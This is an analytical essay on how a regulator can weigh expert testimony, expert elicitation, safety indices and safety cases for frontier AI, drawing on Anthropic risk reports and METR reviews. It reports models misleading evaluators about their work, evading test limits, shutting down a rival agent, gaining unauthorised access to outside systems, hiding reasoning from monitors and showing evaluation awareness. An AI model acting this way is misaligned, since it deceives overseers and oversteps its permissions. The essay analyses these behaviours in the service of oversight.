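On the factual questions, the regulator still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could have good reasons to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. He listed five sources of evidence, all of which are somewhat weaker in AI safety.

A novice listening to two experts argue can notice when one answers every objection and the other leaves the main ones unanswered. This is modest evidence that the first expert knows more, even though many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether they are true. Goldman warns against relying on quick, fluent replies, which coaching can produce. Regulators could therefore ask for the exchange in writing, with each objection numbered, which helps them see what remains unanswered and removes the advantage of speaking well. METR's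 published objections to Anthropic's risk reports come close to this format.

Agreement among other experts is harder to use than it looks. Let H be the claim that a model is dangerous, and X and Y two experts who believe it. The weight of their joint testimony is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, not H)],

where P(Y | X, H) is the chance that Y believes the claim given that X does and that it is true. Say X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's opinion alone has a ratio of 4, which moves a regulator from 50% confidence to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and works independently, the ratio becomes 16 and the confidence 94%. If Y simply repeats whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 and the confidence stays at 80%, and it would stay there if a thousand such people signed a letter. Most real cases lie between these.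 If Y would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the confidence rises to about 86%.

In AI safety, many experts read the same few system cards, because only the developers have the underlying records. They also train one another and meet at the same conferences. Agreement between two experts is stronger evidence when they have tested the model separately, or when one has checked the other's reasoning for mistakes. A regulator should therefore ask what each expert examined before counting how many take each side.

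Goldman's third source is credentials and the opinions of "meta-experts", who judge other experts. These work best when a field agrees on what competence involves. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks that underlies today's systems. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun dismisses the idea. The award is excellent evidence that all three understand neural networks, but a regulator can't use it to choose between them on this question. Safety engineers and even historians may also know more than model builders about how an accident in a company unfolds.

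Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest to obtain. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, but that would probably explain only part of the gap. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for a developer and own shares in it, and others depend on developers for access.

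Excluding everyone with a tie to an AI company would leave a regulator with little knowledge of how the newest systems behave. Critics of the companies have interests too, since research groups that study catastrophic risk raise money from donors who fear it. Goldman thinks the most serious bias is one that a whole field shares, because checking one member against another won't expose it. A regulator can guard against shared bias by including some people from outside the field. It can also give extra weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's interest, such as an OpenAI employee's report that one of the company's monitors has failed.

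Goldman thought that track records might be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. A novice in 2001 couldn't check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Some predictions about AI can be checked much sooner, such as whether a model will solve a given set of problems by December. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so a regulator has to decide how much an expert's record on smaller questions should count when judging their predictions about catastrophe.

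*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether outsiders can dependably move from doubt to a better-justified belief by judging the reliability of rival experts. That may be right for a member of the public with little time, but a regulator can hire staff, demand records, and pay for an experiment for which the rivals have predicted different results. Goldman deliberately set such options aside by assuming that his novice lacked the time or money to learn more. When a dispute is important and a test could settle it, the regulator should usually commission the test before trying to rank the experts.

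### Collecting estimates from a group

When no test is available in time, a regulator can ask several experts for probability estimates. An unstructured meeting tends to favour the views of the most senior or most confident person. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining the experts' estimates. Its methods differ mostly in how much the experts talk to each other and how the organisers combine their answers.

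Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator sends back an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their own answers. The rounds continue until the answers change little, and the facilitator reports the median and the spread. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one. But experts may drift towards the middle because they are tired of explaining themselves, so convergence doesn't prove that they have learned from the process.

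The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to let experts learn from each other without having to reach consensus. The organisers first turn the problem into questions with a definite answer, such as "In how many of the next 1,000 deployments will this agent use a password that nobody gave it?" rather than "Is this agent dangerous?" Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses why they differ. Often two people have read the question differently, or one knows of a result that the others missed. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average those.

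### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives the same weight to an expert who is usually right as to one who is usually wrong. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

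The calibration score measures how well the expert's answers fit that pattern. If p is the list of expected shares and s the list of actual shares over N questions, the mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. For large N, this is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). A score near 1 indicates a very good fit, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

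An expert who always gives very wide ranges could be well calibrated but useless, so the information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the same kind of formula compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over the whole plausible range. An expert whose central 90% range symmetrically covers half of the plausible range scores about 0.37, and one whose range covers a quarter scores about 0.95. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

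In this invented example, three experts have each answered 20 test questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals.

| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Carla | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 54% |

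The truth fell outside Ben's 90% ranges 8 times in 20, when it should have done so about twice. He gives the most precise answers, though, and would probably sound the most impressive in a hearing. Carla is a little less well calibrated than Ana, but her answers are more informative, so she gets slightly more weight than Ana.

The regulator now asks how likely a new agent is to cause more than ten unauthorised break-ins in a year. Ana says 20%, Ben says 2% and Carla says 10%. The average is 10.7% with equal weights and 14.6% with Cooke's weights. If the regulator set a limit of 12%, the agent would pass with equal weights and fail with Cooke's.

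Performance weighting seems to help, though the evidence is less one-sided than its supporters sometimes suggest. In 2017, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies, using some of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33, as measured by calibration multiplied by information. An earlier check by Robert Clemen found that it won in only 9 of 14, which could easily be chance. The 2017 gains also came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted answers were on average less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the held-back questions. Cooke's method also sets its weights using calibration multiplied by information, the same measure used to judge its success.

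For a regulator worried about rare disasters, a range that is too narrow may be more dangerous than one that is too wide. The regulator would be prudent to calculate the answer both ways. Nobody needs to settle the argument about weights if both answers fall on the same side of the limit. If they fall on different sides, the regulator knows its decision depends on 20 test questions.

Those questions are also hard to write about AI. Organisers could use a developer's unpublished results or last quarter's count of monitoring alerts. An expert from that company might already know the answers, so the questions should draw on data from several companies. Skill at answering them also may not carry over to judging whether an agent could survive an attempt to shut it down.

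### The forecasting record of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run the longest series of tests of how well AI experts predict. In 2022 it brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, but a regulator relying on either one would not have expected the result.

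Later panels have made the same kind of mistake. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AISI made a similar mistake about the hardened network, as did ARC Prize about the puzzle games.

In the biology trial, far fewer novices with AI completed the core laboratory stages than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which is a reason not to assume that everything will happen sooner and be worse than experts say. These few cases suggest that experts underestimate what models will score and may overestimate how quickly those scores translate into things people can do. A regulator could reasonably assume that tests will become too easy sooner than experts estimate, while leaving their estimates of real harm unchanged until somebody has checked those too.

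The forecasts that matter most to policy have no track record. One example, which nobody can score for years, comes from the institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters said 2047.

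The groups are further apart on extinction. In the 2022 exercise, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, barely narrowed the gap. By 2025, many of the short-term questions had resolved, but accuracy on them gave no clear reason to prefer the worried forecasters to the unworried ones. A regulator that reported a single average of the two groups would hide the exercise's most useful finding, that careful people who had heard each other's arguments still differed eightfold.

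### Seven experts grade nine companies

Some experts go further than estimating and award grades. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

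The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and put it on grading sheets. They drew mainly on what companies had published, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes, and added a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including governance specialists and computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then graded the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator in a domain should count and graded against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

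Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just below 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who agreed or from one who gave an A and another who gave an F. This matters when small differences attract attention. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In the July edition it scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the results table shows a C with a downward arrow, though the accompanying text still calls it a C+. If one of a domain's four reviewers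 marks a company a full grade lower than last time, the company's overall score drops by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's whole fall. The new edition also had one new reviewer and two new indicators, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from the decline.

Larger changes in score deserve more attention, but they can also have mundane causes. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but it had also, for the first time, failed to return the survey, and the reviewers could grade only what they could see. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

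Critics can fairly object that the index reflects one view of risk. Existential safety counts for as much as all current harms together. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another treats military work as a potential harm, and at least one reviewer marked Anthropic down for "questionable military engagements". A defence ministry might count the same contracts in the company's favour. Several panellists have campaigned publicly on AI risk, so in Goldman's terms the seven are not independent of one another in judging how serious that risk is, though campaigning isn't a financial conflict.

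The published grades allow a partial check of how much the domain weights affect the results. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so changing the weights could hardly alter the order of the top three. The one exception is risk assessment, where OpenAI has a slight lead over Anthropic that the letters don't show. Lower down, the weights matter a great deal. Meta is well ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, but it has a D- for current harms and Alibaba Cloud has a C-. If current harms counted for more than about 39% of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta. A regulator who cares mostly about present harm to users could therefore accept every grade and still rank Alibaba Cloud above Meta.

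The reviewers' comments are often more useful than their grades. OpenAI got the best grade for risk assessment, partly because of its wide-ranging external tests. But the reviewers also noted that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the index recommends that it assess internal risks first. The Hugging Face break-in, during OpenAI's internal testing of an unreleased model, happened in the same month. The reviewers' comment came close to identifying this weakness, which the grade didn't reflect. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly advises buyers to use the scores to compare how suppliers govern themselves, because the scores don't certify how safely any one model performs.

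### Reporting disagreement without a grade

When experts disagree, as they do about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out the competing views and the evidence behind them. It awards no grades and recommends no particular policies. Governments and international bodies nominated the panel that advised its many authors.

This limits the experts to the questions where their views deserve the most weight, but it gives much less help to a regulator that has to make a decision soon. The regulator can't learn from the report whether a particular company's monitoring is good enough. Because so many people must accept the text, its wording may also become more cautious, and a reader can't always tell whether "experts disagree" means an even split or two dissenters.

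A regulator could start from the international report to learn which facts are disputed, then use the comments in the index to find weaknesses at a particular company. If it wants a grade, it would do better to set its own weights, publish them, and ask experts to score each indicator separately. The regulator would then have to defend the weights itself while relying on experts to judge the companies.

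### When can an AI system do the grading?

Seven people can grade nine companies but can't read a million records of agents' actions, so evaluators increasingly give that work to language models. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that when GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that such judges can favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

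High agreement between a grader and human reviewers can be misleading when violations are rare. If 2% of records contain a violation, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 98% of the time but catches no violations. An assessor instead needs to know the share of violations that the grader catches and the share of clean records that it wrongly flags. These figures can also be used to estimate the true violation rate. If the grader flags 5% of records, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of clean records, the true rate is about (5 − 3)/(80 − 3), or 2.6%. To get these figures, people must check a random sample of the records that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal what it missed. When violations are rare, they may also need to plant some.

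An AI grader is most defensible when the question has an answer that people can verify, such as whether an agent used a password that nobody had given it. The grader should come from a different developer than the system it grades, because related models may miss the same errors and a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. The assessor also has to check that text written by the graded system can't sway the grader, since a capable agent might try to do this. The assessor should remeasure the grader's error rates whenever either model changes.

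The case is weaker for open-ended judgement. The Hugging Face investigators trusted their AI agents' judgement less than a human researcher's, and in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents found fewer broken tasks than human engineers did. Such agents are still useful for deciding where people should look first. A model can also list arguments about acceptable risk, or show how weighting the criteria differently would change a ranking. But its preference for one weighting comes from training that a developer controlled, so a regulator that adopted that preference would be letting a company help set the standard for its own industry.

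### What to record when deferring

A regulator that defers to experts should keep a record that names them and describes what each of them examined, how they were paid and what ties they have to developers. The record should also state the exact question they answered, worded so that events could prove their answer right or wrong. "The panel found the agent acceptable" does not meet this standard, because it merges an estimate of the risk with a decision about how much risk to allow.

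Regulators need to record dissent as carefully as the majority view. A useful entry might read: "Five evaluators estimated the chance of an unauthorised break-in within six months. Four gave figures between 1% and 3%. The fifth gave 15%, because the tests did not cover agents that share a network. Two of the four had worked for the developer in the past year. We set the limit at 4%." A reader can work out from this entry that the plain average is between 3.8% and 5.4%, which could be above or below the limit. The regulator must therefore explain why it did or didn't give the fifth evaluator equal weight.

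The entry also records the easiest way to resolve the dispute, which is to test agents on a shared network. If the agent is released and breaks into something by that route, the regulator will know which experts to consult first next time. After a few years of such entries, the regulator would have a record of which experts were right about which questions. The field still lacks such a record, and it is what Goldman's novice most wants.

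## How can mixed evidence be turned into one verdict?

A regulator assessing a new agent may have test scores, monitoring records, an auditor's report with two passages missing, and five expert estimates, one far above the rest. A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author has to explain what each piece of evidence supports, so a critic can challenge a particular step. Counting the favourable items against the unfavourable ones won't produce a sensible verdict, because one broken safeguard can matter more than a dozen good scores.

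British regulators have long required safety cases in dangerous industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases. The operator has to argue that its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument. This approach may suit frontier AI, since nobody yet knows enough to write a complete list of rules.

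### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim about a system in a particular use. Subclaims support it, and evidence supports the subclaims. A defeater is a reason part of the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate.

Elm is a hypothetical agent that repairs billing software for electricity suppliers. Its developer's top-level claim is that Elm will not cause a power cut in the next six months if it works only on billing servers.

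| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Elm can't get from the billing servers to the grid's controls | Security testers tried for two weeks and failed | An engineer's laptop sometimes connects to both |
| Elm wouldn't try, even if it could | It made no attempt in 2,000 simulated repairs | It may have recognised the simulations |
| A monitor would stop an attempt in time | In 18 of 20 drills, the monitor caught staff playing the part of Elm | Elm may be better than the staff at avoiding notice |

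*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of argument a developer can use. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. A control argument is that restraints would stop the system from causing one, as in the claims about Elm's isolation and monitor. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even if it could do harm, as in the claim that Elm wouldn't try. A deference argument relies on a trusted AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe.

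Inability arguments are the simplest, but they stop working as models improve. If Elm's developer builds the agent on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network in every run, the developer could hardly argue that Elm lacks the skill to break into a network. It would then have to rely on arguments about control or trustworthiness, which are harder to test.

### Layers and chains

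A power cut requires all three of Elm's subclaims to fail, so they act as layers of protection. Suppose the regulator puts their chances of failing at 2%, 10% and 10%, perhaps after a structured expert elicitation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000.

But the last two layers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Elm is good at hiding its aims from anyone who watches it. It would then have behaved well in the simulations, and it would also evade the monitor. If each layer's total chance of failure is still 10%, each must fail for its own separate reasons in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is therefore

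0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

instead of the 1% that independence implies. The risk of a power cut rises to about 1 in 950. A regulator who simply multiplied the original figures would have counted one assumption, that Elm isn't hiding anything, as two separate reasons for confidence.

Other parts of the case are claims that must all be true. The developer must have tested the same version that it installs. Suppliers must keep Elm on the billing servers. The test records must be accurate. And there must be no other route to a power cut, though a fault in billing software could easily mark thousands of customers as unpaid and cut them off remotely. If the regulator is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true. With ten such claims, it could be only 60% sure.

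Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain. If one careless team could spoil all four links at once, failures would tend to occur together, and the chance that every link holds would be higher than 81%. An assessor therefore needs to know how the claims fit together before deciding whether dependence between them weakens the overall case.

The regulator's confidence in Elm can be higher than its 81% confidence in the argument, because Elm may be harmless even if a link in the argument is broken. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance of Elm being harmless in that case. Its confidence in the top claim is then 81% plus 60% of the other 19%, or about 93%. An assessor can therefore reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, as METR has done with Anthropic.

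### Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible.

Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It made the general claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, these claims support inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

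In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the conclusion. It agreed with the first general claim but only "mostly" with the other two. METR had seen the unredacted report and a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, interviewed key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to pursue a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing anything down. If so, Anthropic could have been overconfident about both the model's tendencies and how well monitoring would work. Elm's case has the same kind of shared weakness. METR still considered significant hidden reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

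METR also objected to evidence that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. Anthropic had pointed to how easily Opus 4 could be tricked with malicious instructions as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this barely counted as evidence, and that seems right, because a model that is easy to trick may still be able to carry out complex plans.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR considered none of the remaining issues serious enough to change the conclusion. A regulator should want to see both counts, because the final one describes the revised report and the earlier one shows how many problems Anthropic had missed on its own.

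### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted tendencies, was sensitive enough, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of.

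Assessors can use known misses to estimate how much else an assessment has missed. Suppose outsiders independently find ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer's assessment had already caught six of them. The assessment seems to catch about 60% of the kinds that exist. If it has found 30 kinds in total, there are probably about 50. The outsiders found four of the 20 it missed, so about 16 remain undetected. The true number could be higher, because behaviour that is hard for the developer to detect is often hard for outsiders too.

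METR also relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. How much this should count depends on whether an unsafe model would have caused an incident by then, and whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model is safe, and an unsafe one would have a 25% chance of causing a noticed incident in its first few weeks. If those weeks pass without one, the assessor's confidence rises only to 92%. It should rise even less if the assessor is worried that the model would wait for a better opportunity to cause harm.

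Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. One of these, a serious incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed it. The company found it while collecting records to share with METR, then searched about 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found no other case as serious.

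The January incident took place during a hacking test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Since this was a test, METR's remark about public use was still correct. But an assessor who treats a lack of known incidents as evidence should ask how hard anyone has looked for them.

In May 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI models would automate research and development. Anthropic had used a staff survey as evidence. METR objected to the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of ten people would move the result by ten percentage points. METR also pointed out that models could greatly speed up AI research before they automated all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

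METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator could reasonably act on this verdict for Opus 4.6, but it shouldn't accept the same argument for a stronger model, because the later evidence the argument depends on is about Opus 4.6.

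### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its second periodic risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covered models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to what models did in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 misled users and evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of test environments. When several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival.

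Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately bad training processes makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training of these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
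- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that, starting from even odds, an "unlikely" subclaim would by itself reduce the chance of hidden misalignment to 20%, and a "somewhat unlikely" one would reduce it to 35%. All four subclaims, two of each kind, would together reduce it to about 1.8%. But the experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have exposed a serious problem, and the current assessment depends on similar tests. If these two subclaims amount to one, the chance rises to about 6.8%. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken both.

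In a separate claim in the report, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. The case against this danger therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, so an outside reviewer with limited time should probably examine those four subclaims first.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The earlier rating had apparently relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had become too good for the best tests.

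A company has little commercial reason to say its products have become riskier, so Anthropic's higher risk rating is fairly credible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises the company for disclosing more mistakes than he expected, although his praise assumes that it didn't leave out the worst ones. Outsiders still need to check whether the new rating is high enough.

### METR's two autumn reviews

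METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions before publication. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about this review, summarises the verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

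METR's November review of the automated-research section drew on much more evidence. METR received a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, and The Indian Express describes an 11-week investigation. The review found that the risk was low but that Anthropic's early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed.

A system can cross an early-warning threshold and still pose a low risk, because the threshold should be well below the point of danger. That low risk is no reason to ignore the warning, just as a smoothly running engine is no reason to ignore a fuel light. The warning looked clearer by October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the companion study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

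The evidence in that study was also mixed. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's benchmark scores were growing only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things. If half the time needed to improve a model were spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole process only 1.85 times as fast. But METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The benchmark figure seems the safer basis for a verdict.

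Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

If thezvi's heading is accurate, both autumn reviews reached a verdict of "low", but the November review deserves more weight. In November METR could compare Anthropic's argument with data from inside the company, while in October it could judge mainly whether the argument was coherent.

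### What does "very low" mean?

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Even careful readers can lose track of such words. In its 2025 review, METR called the same risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the conclusions. METR also described Anthropic's February argument about automated research as claiming a "very low" risk, yet rud.is reports that the August rating "stays" at "low".

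Other fields attach numbers to their phrases.

| Field | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| International climate reports | Very unlikely | A chance of at most 10% |
| US intelligence | Very unlikely | A chance of 5% to 20% |
| Side effects of medicines | Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients |
| Aircraft certification | Extremely remote | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour |

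Each risk figure also needs a time period. A "very low" risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1%. Readers also need to know whether the figure covers one model or the whole company, and whether it is the total risk or only what the model adds to existing dangers.

Developers can reasonably object that a precise figure would suggest knowledge they don't have. Nuclear power illustrates the problem. American regulators use a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the Fukushima disaster in 2011, reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 years, and at least five had suffered such damage, or about one every 2,900 years. Many of these reactors were outside the United States, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to be cautious about calculated risks.

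Still, people could see the gap only because they had a number, rather than a phrase like "very low", to compare with the record. Uncertain developers could give a range, such as 0.01% to 2% a year, and explain what would move their estimate towards either end. Even with a range that wide, a regulator can see whether any of it lies above the limit.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Someone writing a safety case already knows what it is supposed to conclude. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted engineers to spend their effort trying to show that a system is unsafe.

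The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. A company had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Instead, the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they had treated the work as paperwork. They had left open more than 40% of the hazards they identified.

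METR relied on similar evidence from a far shorter record, several uneventful weeks of Opus 4.6 use. But while the Nimrod case used the aircraft's record in place of analysis, METR said how much it depended on the record and still listed the weak subclaims, so readers could disagree.

Independent challenge is the usual remedy for confirmation bias. Anthropic had an internal team and METR criticise its pilot report, and the number of issues fell, which suggests that this helped. But a reviewer who sees only the finished case may miss what its author left out. METR's October review had this limitation because it used only Anthropic's report.

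The regulator can go further by paying a second team to write a counter-case, which argues from the same records that the system will cause harm. A team asked to explain how Elm might cause a power cut would probably think of the remote disconnections sooner than a team asked to show that Elm can't reach the grid. The second team is also biased, but the regulator can compare two opposing arguments more easily than it can guess what is missing from one. Haddon-Cave similarly suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" to keep people's attention on what could go wrong.

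A developer can also state in advance what would invalidate its safety case. Elm's developer might write that its case lapses if Elm connects to anything outside the billing servers, or if the monitor misses more than three of the next 20 drills. METR made a similar request in 2025, asking Anthropic to identify the evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. Anthropic's early-warning threshold works similarly. But the August report also describes an updated threshold for automated research. A failure condition is much less useful if the developer can change it after seeing the results, so the regulator should keep its own copy of the condition.

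It isn't clear how much these remedies achieve. Leveson pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. But the alternative for frontier AI is usually a company's unstructured assurance that its system is safe, which has the same bias and is harder to criticise.

### The regulator's decision

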